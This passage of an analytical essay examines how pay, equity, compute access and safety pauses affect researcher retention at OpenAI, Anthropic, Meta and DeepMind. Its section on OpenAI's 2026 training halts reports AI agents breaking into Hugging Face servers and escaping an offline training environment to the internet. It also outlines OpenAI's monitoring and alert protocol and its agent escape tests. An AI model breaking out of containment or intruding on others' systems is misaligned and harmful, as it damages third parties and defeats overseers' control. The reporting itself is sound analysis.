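Chen also told staff that he, Altman and other leaders were talking "around the clock" to people with outside offers, and that the company was "recalibrating" pay, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. OpenAI had already made individual counteroffers to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Nolan reported in June 2025 that these included retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more. A retention bonus gives people a reason to stay only until they have met its conditions, while equity that vests slowly can do so for years.

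Chen would not keep people if doing so meant treating the rest of the team unfairly. Matching a $300 million offer over four years would cost $75 million a year, 50 times the average OpenAI employee's stock pay. Colleagues doing similar work would have reason to feel cheated, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers for that reason.

Letting researchers leave also caused resentment. Cheng Lu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote on X that he was "really disappointed" that the leadership had not kept four colleagues who had gone to Meta. He later deleted the post. Counteroffers could be more unfair during a pause, because the company might pay the most to capabilities researchers whose work had stopped while safety researchers worked longer hours to fix the problem.

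In August 2025, on the eve of GPT-5's release, Altman announced bonuses for a much larger group of about 1,000 OpenAI employees, a third of the workforce, according to NDTV. The bonuses were for researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. Top researchers were due to receive several million dollars each, and engineers hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would pay in quarterly instalments over two years, in cash, shares or a mixture, according to Mezha's *OpenAI to pay multi-million dollar bonuses to individual employees*.

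Paying the bonus in instalments gives staff a reason to stay if, as is usual, those who leave forfeit the unpaid part. For example, a researcher due $4 million in eight quarterly payments of $500,000 would lose $3.5 million by leaving after the first payment and $500,000 by leaving just before the last. This incentive shrinks every quarter and ends in 2027 for about 1,000 people at roughly the same time. Bonuses like these delay departures, and unless the company renews them, some of the people who stayed may leave together.

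Delaying departures may be enough during a pause. When OpenAI halted some of its training in the summer of 2026, bonus recipients had yet to receive about half their instalments. The researcher in this example would have $2 million still to come, which is little compared with a $100 million offer but far more than the $250,000 gap between staying and leaving in the earlier calculation. OpenAI also gave the bonuses to people who had not threatened to leave, so nobody had to find a rival offer to get one.

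### Vesting rules, share sales and the exit agreements of 2024

The bonuses gave staff a reason to stay, but OpenAI's changes to its vesting rules meant that new staff lost less by leaving. With a twelve-month cliff, someone who has the 20,000-share grant described earlier and resigns after eleven months gets nothing. If the shares vest monthly from the first day, she leaves with about 4,600 of them. The newest staff would therefore have less financial reason to stay during a pause than before. Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, expected most start-ups not to follow. He noted that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers had risen by more than 30 percent in a year, while the typical start-up package, measured in shares, was about half its 2022 size.

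Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the total that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out through tender offers at $14 billion. That money makes it easier for some employees to leave, though perhaps less than the total suggests. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with a great deal of equity very often ask what would happen if their lucrative careers ended. More money may still influence employees who have that fear.

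OpenAI filed for a stock-exchange listing in June 2026, but in September Altman said it would not list that year because its safety work had to get further first, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. A decision made on safety grounds had therefore already delayed employees' chance to sell their shares freely. The delay hurts employees less if another tender offer takes place in the meantime. A reported plan to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion suggests that some investors still expected the company to grow.

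That expectation matters because employees stay for their equity partly in the hope that it will grow. OpenAI's valuation rose by 70 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in unvested shares and expects them to triple. She turns down $20 million in stock from an established company because she thinks staying will bring her $30 million. If a pause convinces her that her shares will never rise above today's price, staying is worth only $10 million to her and she accepts the offer. Equity can therefore stop retaining people even when the share price holds steady.

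In May 2024, before this contest, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then dropped the terms and released most former employees from the promise.

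The agreements mainly protected the company from criticism, but they also made leaving on bad terms more expensive. They would have been especially harmful in a dispute over a pause, because a researcher who resigned over a broken safety commitment would have had to choose between speaking about it and keeping her shares. They also gave staff a reason to distrust later promises about pay, which a company would need them to believe if it offered future payments for staying through a pause.

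### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to financial data that the company showed to investors and the Wall Street Journal reported. The total was about $6 billion, or 46.2 percent of the year's revenue. The equivalent share was 32.6 percent at Palantir, 14.6 percent at Google and 5.9 percent at Facebook, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. OpenAI's average was also about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, according to the Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*.

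Companies that spend this much are less able to raise pay further during a pause. Granting staff more shares does not use up cash, but it reduces the stakes of the other owners, who would already be worried about slower growth.

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) ("How much an OpenAI employee earns in the United Kingdom") splits the average into about $1.06 million in salary and $2 million in stock. The average package more than doubled from $1.47 million a year earlier.

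The average is a poor guide to a typical researcher's pay. The London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs, who presumably earn much less, and among 110 people a few very large packages can raise the average. The stock figure is an accounting expense, not an amount staff received in cash. Infobae attributes the jump to competition with Meta. The timing fits, but more senior hires in London could also explain it.

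Anthropic's stock pay expense has risen even faster, from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The 2026 figure excludes restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that depended on the company listing and, in most cases, on four years of service. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic had yet to record $26.8 billion in stock pay expense, mostly for these units.

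That last figure is more useful than annual pay for judging retention, because it roughly measures what staff have still to earn by staying. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK, so the figure averages about $5 million per employee. Long-serving staff may hold far more, and recent hires in ordinary jobs far less. Companies generally record such awards at the shares' value on the day they grant them, so if the price has risen since then, staff would lose more by leaving than the accounts show.

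Anthropic's filing also describes limits on how soon many employees can sell their shares after the listing. On the first trading day, eligible holders may sell up to 10 percent of the shares covered by these limits, and they may sell a further 35 percent after the annual results. The limits delay sales, but like tender offers, they give people with vested shares little reason to stay.

### Which companies keep their staff

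SignalFire's 2025 retention figures, which put Anthropic first, are still the best known. For Anthropic, the firm counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later (Jackson, 2025, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). If the other companies' figures cover the same period, most of the people counted joined before the AI boom, and the two years ended before Meta began its recruiting drive, so the figures cannot show how well any company withstood it.

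Newer figures are scarce. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) does not compare retention between AI companies, and The Pragmatic Engineer was still using the older comparison in 2026. The 2026 report puts yearly attrition among engineers at about 9 percent across twelve large technology companies. OpenAI kept 67 percent of a group for two years, which is equivalent to losing about 18 percent a year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the 9 percent includes long-serving engineers, who tend to leave less often.

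Zeki Data, a British firm, made the most recent comparison between the companies. It used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and non-technical staff. For each company, it divided the number of people hired by the number who left (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

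| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hires still there after two years (SignalFire's 2025 report) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Yearly loss implied by that share | 11% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind's ratio had fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, but a ratio like this depends on hiring as much as on departures. Zeki also found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97 percent a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152 percent. If 2025 was an average year, OpenAI lost roughly 21 people for every 100 it had in January and hired about 118, while Anthropic lost 7. If OpenAI had hired only 21, its ratio would have dropped from 5.7 to 1 with no extra resignations. The ratio of a company that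 stops hiring during a pause will also drop, so the drop alone does not prove that more researchers are leaving.

Anthropic is still well ahead in the estimates, perhaps partly because of whom its rivals tried to hire. A source close to Meta's recruiting told Wired that Meta considered Anthropic less of a cultural fit and concentrated on OpenAI and Google.

Company-wide averages can also hide the loss of an important team. Only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Meta's Llama model still worked at Meta in August 2025, according to Jackson. At DeepMind, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, had left by August 2026. A company planning a pause would learn more from tracking departures among the few dozen people it could not replace than from its overall retention rate.

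According to Zeki's data, 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, 21 percent joined Meta and 14 percent joined OpenAI. Three in five therefore took their knowledge to one of these three direct competitors.

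## Researchers whose projects lost computing power at OpenAI and Meta

Between 2023 and 2026, several groups at OpenAI ran short of computing power, and some of their members left even though they had kept their jobs and, as far as anyone has reported, their full pay. In October 2025 Meta went further and cut jobs in its long-standing AI research group. Both companies were choosing between projects, and neither had stopped work because it was dangerous. But a pause could put capabilities researchers in a similar position, with the same salary and few experiments to run.

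### What OpenAI promised its Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

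The team needed a great deal of computing power because it planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to work on the harder problems. The promise probably helped with recruitment too. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) noted that OpenAI urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it, and that Leike said 20 percent "is not a small amount". Most of his old team joined the new one.

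The wording could be read in more than one way. The 20 percent referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also offered it for the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute. One person familiar with the team's work said there was never a clear way to calculate the amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It might have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the fourth year.

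About six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between those reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did publish an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

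These accounts don't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The team lasted about ten months, so if the company owed 5 percent a year, only about 4 percent was due by the end. If it owed most of the total in the fourth year, almost nothing was due. But chips promised for 2027 are of little use to a researcher who needs them this quarter.

### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his two days later. In posts on X, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times "struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so computing power was only part of his complaint. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members.

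Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never returned to work after Altman came back, although he formally remained an employee for another six months. Without him, the team had nobody with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the shortage dated from the team's earliest days, before the dispute over Altman.

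Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, in a job that Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, said sounded almost identical to his old one. At both companies, his research topics included automating alignment research. Because the work barely changed, his move is better evidence than most that an employer's support for a project can decide where a researcher works, though he may also have received better pay. Lazzaro thought a company's record on safety was becoming a recruiting advantage, alongside large pay packages and access to thousands of chips.

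Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build a safe AI system that surpasses human intelligence and to avoid the distraction of commercial products at first. He did not publicly blame his resignation on a particular safety dispute, according to Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) ("How fear of an out-of-control AI").

At least six other safety researchers had left various OpenAI teams in the months before Kahn wrote. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight people who had left since the May resignations, including the co-founder John Schulman. Some of these people may never have lacked computing power.

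After the team ended, Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike by describing a safety programme that put more weight on testing models already in development and less on theories about how to make future models safe. Someone who had joined Superalignment to study future systems could be redeployed with the same employer and salary but still lose the work she came for. Moving capabilities researchers into safety work during a pause would be a bigger change.

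### The shift of resources to ChatGPT

In late 2025 and early 2026, other OpenAI researchers made similar complaints. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models often got no computing credits when they applied, or too few to find out whether an idea worked.

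Granting only part of the computing power a project needs can be as useless as refusing it. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a month to give a clear result, 200 chips for a month may give no usable result.

The teams behind OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, felt neglected. A former senior employee described feeling like a "second-class citizen to the main bets". In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests, Altman sent a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*, the memo postponed side projects on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. The memo explains only part of the researchers' trouble, because these side projects were mostly products.

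Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected their account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up "the majority of our compute and investment" and that hundreds of projects had come from researchers themselves. Both sides could be right, because research on language models can be long-term and foundational. OpenAI could use most of its chips for such research and still give very few to people who wanted to try something else. Chen did not say in his statement how much computing power those people got.

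The report linked three departures to the shift: Jerry Tworek, Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham. Only Tworek's clearly involved computing power.

Tworek, a vice-president of research, had worked at OpenAI for seven years and led its work on models that reason through problems step by step. He wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said that the leadership refused his requests for more chips and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising, so he would have seen refusing the chips as a scientific judgement.

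Tworek left in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises a podcast interview in which he gave broader reasons. He wanted to do risky fundamental research and thought rigid divisions between teams made that hard. He also blamed high pay, because it makes people reluctant to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail. High pay may therefore keep researchers at a company while making them less willing to take risks in their work.

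Tworek went on to found Core Automation, which The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes as an AI lab working on new learning methods beyond pre-training and RL. The company presumably has far fewer chips than OpenAI, but Tworek can decide how to use them. For someone in his position, controlling a modest supply may be worth more than waiting for access to a huge one.

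Vallone had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users who were becoming emotionally dependent on it or showing signs of mental distress. Two people familiar with her exit said she had an "impossible" mission, and The Irish Times report does not link her departure to a refused request for chips. She joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. When a senior researcher leaves for a rival, their former colleagues have a contact there.

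Cunningham, an economist, resigned in September 2025, three months before the code red. His complaint was about publishing. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), citing Wired, reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economics work. He now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, a non-profit research organisation (METR, *Tom Cunningham*).

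More people left as OpenAI closed other projects. It shut Sora in March 2026, three months after signing a three-year licensing deal with Disney for it. Before the closure, insiders had described a shortage of computing capacity. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, left in April without giving a reason, according to RB.RU's *Три топ-менеджера покинули OpenAI за один день* ("Three top managers left OpenAI in one day"). Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI for Science, left at about the same time, and the company split his team among other research groups.

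智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI in chaos as 11 leading figures leave") counted at least 11 departures of senior executives and project leaders between April and mid-July. The total is weak evidence that people left over computing power, because it includes Fidji Simo, who stepped down for health reasons, and three people who left for Meta after running Stargate, OpenAI's project to build more computing capacity.

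OpenAI was also attracting researchers at the time. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that several key employees of Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in the month that Tworek left. Moving chips to one kind of research makes a company less attractive to some people and possibly more attractive to others. A broad pause would not attract researchers in this way unless the company gave the freed chips to work that researchers elsewhere wanted to do.

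### Meta's cuts in October 2025

Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) had to compete with product teams for computing power, according to CNBC's sources, as relayed by R&D World. On 22 October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs across FAIR and its AI product and infrastructure teams. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The cuts spared TBD Lab, a new unit that included many of that summer's highly paid recruits, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

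Meta immediately cut off the affected staff's access to its internal systems and gave them a month's paid notice, during which they did not have to work. They were due 16 weeks of severance pay, plus two weeks for each year of service. The company encouraged them to apply for its other jobs, according to the Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025).

Meta dismissed people, so it is harder to tell what its researchers would have done if they had kept their pay and lost only computing power. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, soon had a start-up, which The Decoder suggested as a possible home for Tworek. But LeCun had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he had reason to leave even without the cuts. A company that wants to restart paused work should probably avoid Meta's approach, since dismissed researchers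 are free to join a rival and have little reason to come back.

### Computing power as part of a researcher's reward

Very few researchers could pay for large experiments themselves, so they depend on an employer for chips. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, running 1,000 of them all year would cost about $17.5 million, nearly 12 times the average OpenAI employee's annual stock pay.

The earlier calculation of whether a researcher stays can include this. Let A be the yearly value she puts on the computing power she can use now, B the value of what a rival promises her, and p the fraction of that promise she expects the rival to keep. She stays as long as

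C + (1 − d)E + M + A ≥ R + pB − K

Suppose the same researcher's pay and share price are unchanged, A and B are both $0.4 million, and she fully trusts the rival. Staying is worth $2.4 million and leaving $2.2 million, so she stays. If a pause takes away all her computing power, staying is worth only $2.0 million and she leaves, even though her pay hasn't changed. But if she expects the rival to deliver only half of what it promises, leaving is also worth $2.0 million and she has no reason to prefer either job. A researcher who remembers Superalignment might well be that cautious about any company's promise.

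The OpenAI cases fit this reasoning, but they can't show how large A is. Reporters named the people who left but did not count those who lost chips and stayed. Tworek's dispute with Pachocki, Leike's distrust of the leadership and the prospect of running a company could each have been enough reason to leave.

A safety pause could be easier for researchers to accept than these cuts. When executives refuse chips to one team and give them to another, they are judging whose ideas are worth pursuing. A pause that stops everyone's training because of a dangerous test result implies no such judgement, and the work may resume.

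A pause in frontier RL training could also cause more departures, because rivals would have more use for the researchers it idled. Tworek said that the major companies were all refining the same technology and that researchers outside the mainstream would struggle to find a place. The researchers idled by a pause would be people who do the work those companies want.

A company that pauses may find it easier to offer computing power than OpenAI did, since halting training frees some chips. It could reserve a stated number of chip-hours each quarter for the affected researchers' permitted work, such as studying why a model misbehaved. Unlike a promise of 20 percent over four years, a quarterly amount would let staff check within three months whether they had received the promised computing power.

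## OpenAI's training pauses of July to October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that should have been offline. After each incident, OpenAI halted part of its frontier training for safety reasons, which none of the companies in the earlier cases had done. The halts were short, but they are much closer than those cases to the pause that Jurkovic worried about in 2023.

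### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI described the first halt in three posts: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18, *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 and *Research acceleration* (2026) on September 6. It disclosed the end of the second halt on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

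| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI shuts down its training container service, which provides sealed software environments for running code. It also stops research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. |
| Two weeks after the July incident | RL training stops on the latest models that OpenAI means to release. |
| August 7 | Early evidence suggests that Astra, an unreleased model, may have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI restricts work on it to more secure systems. |
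| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the two-week halt. Its largest planned RL run is still on hold. |
| August 28 | The largest run restarts. Some small experimental runs stay on hold. |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra. |
| September 20 | OpenAI stops a training run after the second incident. It then pauses all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. |
| October 1 | RL training and internal use of frontier models restart. |
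| October 23 | OpenAI discloses the restart. |

OpenAI has not published exact dates for the two-week halt. If the halt began with the shutdown on July 20, it ended around August 3, and the hold on the largest run lasted 39 days. In August the company called that run "planned", but when it restarted the run, it said the run had been paused, so it is unclear whether training had already begun.

The second halt lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted from September 20, when it stopped the affected run. It decided on the wider pause later, so many staff probably lost slightly less than 11 days.

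A lot of research continued during the first halt. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The second halt was shorter but broader. OpenAI said it covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for the most capable models, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, including for a company's own internal work.

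OpenAI's researchers had come to rely on AI agents to write code and monitor experiments. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at customer prices. Because the September halt covered tool use, which agents need to write and run code, it may have disrupted the daily work of people who had nothing to do with RL training. They could presumably switch to older models, though OpenAI did not say what it allowed.

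The September halt cancelled one group's project, because OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, so these staff could not wait for a restart.

### What staff did during the halts

After July 20, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each type of research separately to decide whether it could resume. RL training fell sharply, though not to zero, while teams rebuilt their procedures to fit the new restrictions. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the chips running RL experiments on Astra-class models were used to test the new safety and security measures, so some RL researchers could keep running familiar kinds of experiments for a different purpose.

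Engineers separated risky work from the internet and other internal systems, removed shared services attackers might exploit, and reduced permanent access for staff and software. They also began using AI models to attack these boundaries in simulations. As each new environment became ready, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into it first. A significant amount of Astra work was still waiting on August 18. This order suits the purpose of a pause, but it means that capabilities researchers, whom rivals most want to hire, wait longest.

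The company also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, uses tools. Automatic detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, which OpenAI wants to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go immediately to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covered. Researchers thus became responsible for responding to alerts, and monitoring took up some of the computing power that they might have used for experiments.

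Part of the alignment work was close to what RL researchers already did. OpenAI wanted better reward models, which score an AI system's behaviour during training, and fewer loopholes that let a system score well without doing its task. Someone who normally designs tasks and scoring rules could work on either problem without changing field. This is a much smaller move than the complete switch to safety research debated under Jurkovic's post. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the company as shifting resources towards safety, but OpenAI did not say how many people changed jobs or for how long.

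During the September halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its own services. Staff then had to fix these, notify the software's maintainers, and improve the systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

All this hurt OpenAI mainly by delaying its research. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Ten average OpenAI employees together receive about $15 million in stock in a year.

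Restrictions on one model also freed chips for work on others. In the week after August 7, chips assigned to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These percentages imply that, for every 1,000 chips assigned beforehand, Astra-class work went from about 255 to 104 and other work from about 745 to 873, so the total fell by about 2 percent. OpenAI also cited anecdotal reports that researchers had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on restricted work.

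Most of OpenAI's RL researchers could still get chips, which is good for retention because Superalignment's members had complained of having too few. But it makes the pause less effective, because researchers can later apply what they learn from experiments on other models to Astra. Experimenting on other models could still make sense if the danger came from Astra itself, since the others presumably lacked its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

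OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter in August were the highest since it began counting in January 2025. That makes it unlikely that most of its researchers were idle. But this average presumably leaves out anyone who ran no experiments, and those are the people a pause would be most likely to drive away.

### Whether OpenAI had planned for this

OpenAI had written rules that applied to part of the slowdown. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company restricted work on Astra the same day the model appeared to be near that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own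 models over such concerns. The August restrictions resembled a conditional pause because they were tied to a capability threshold.

The framework concerns models, and OpenAI's posts about the pauses describe no similar plan for staff. OpenAI defined its new security requirements over the weeks after the July incident, so nobody could have known beforehand exactly which work would meet them. Teams adapted their procedures after the shutdown, and researchers seem to have found other uses for chips partly on their own. The redeployment looks largely improvised, although OpenAI may have had unpublished internal plans.

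OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on July 28 that the company might need to pace AI development, Forkast reported. By then, OpenAI had probably already started doing this on a small scale with its two-week halt, though he spoke of it only as a possibility.

The September halt was more orderly in at least one way. When OpenAI imposed it, the company said the halt would end once it had confirmed that the security gap was closed and had done further testing. Staff knew the conditions for restarting, though not the date. This fits Jurkovic's view that pausing gets easier with practice, but the second halt may also have been easier because it began with a single gap in the company's network restrictions.

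Improvising worked partly because each incident created an urgent list of repairs, and the people whose experiments had stopped were often qualified to help. A company that paused because nobody knew how to make a model safe would have no such list. After a few months, a company would probably run out of engineering repairs that suit an RL researcher and would need projects worth doing for their own sake.

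### Lilian Weng's return and the evidence on departures

The senior researcher Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, rejoined OpenAI around the time of the first halt. In a farewell letter published on July 27, she said that the stress and workload had become more than her body could bear. Her last working day was July 28, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was coming back, according to Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) (roughly, "Lilian Weng returns to OpenAI the day after leaving Thinking Machines Lab for health reasons"). She would lead a team supporting several areas of internal research, including recursive self-improvement.

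The announcement came nine days after the July 20 shutdown, so it probably fell within the two-week halt. OpenAI had said publicly that it was accepting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", but it did not disclose the halt until August 18. She may have heard about it during her job talks, though nobody has reported that she did.

Weng's reasons also had little to do with any pause. Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, attributed her departure from the start-up to stress and illness. Huxiu argued that she wanted to escape a co-founder's unlimited responsibilities but still do research. She had worked at OpenAI from about 2018 to 2024, rising to vice-president of research and safety, and had left without a public quarrel. Her interests had since moved towards models that improve themselves, which matched the new job. Her return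 shows that OpenAI could still attract a senior researcher while some of its training had stopped, though someone with no ties to the company might have reacted differently.

OpenAI did not mention a wave of departures to rivals or special retention grants in its posts about the pauses. Reuters, the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal did not report a wave of departures in their later accounts either. This is only mild evidence that few people left, because the posts and articles were about security and safety, and a company that had lost researchers would have little reason to announce it.

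Even a reliable count of departures might not reveal much. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI lost about 21 researchers and engineers for every 100 in 2025. At that rate, a group of 1,000 would lose about eight people in any two weeks. If a halt raised departures by half, it would lose 12, and an outsider could not distinguish the increase from normal variation. People also need time to interview and negotiate, so someone who decided to leave in August might not do so until November.

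The halts gave researchers little financial reason to leave. In the earlier example, a 39-day halt would cost the researcher about $48,000, far less than moving would. OpenAI's equity may not have lost any value, given its reported fundraising plans. Staff who had received the 2025 bonuses still had instalments to collect.

OpenAI also remained a leading developer. It released Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". OpenAI said it had built Astra on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Researchers therefore didn't have to leave that September to work at the frontier. Anthropic, one of the most likely places for them to go, had also halted some training that summer. Halts of a few weeks under these conditions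 can't show what researchers would do if their main work stopped for a year while competitors released better models.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The best-documented losses at OpenAI in these months were among its safety staff. Around October 1, as frontier training restarted, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Some of their Signal chats with him used disappearing messages. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company dismissed them a week later in simultaneous meetings.

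OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and gave few details. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

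The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been on the team that worked with METR on its investigation of the July attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help. Korbak said that talking to METR was therefore part of his job. Balesni had circulated a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's written reasoning, which people use to check what the model is doing. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets first.

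Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Wang had also signed the open letter in which AI company staff called for an international slowdown, but nothing published shows that this contributed to her dismissal.

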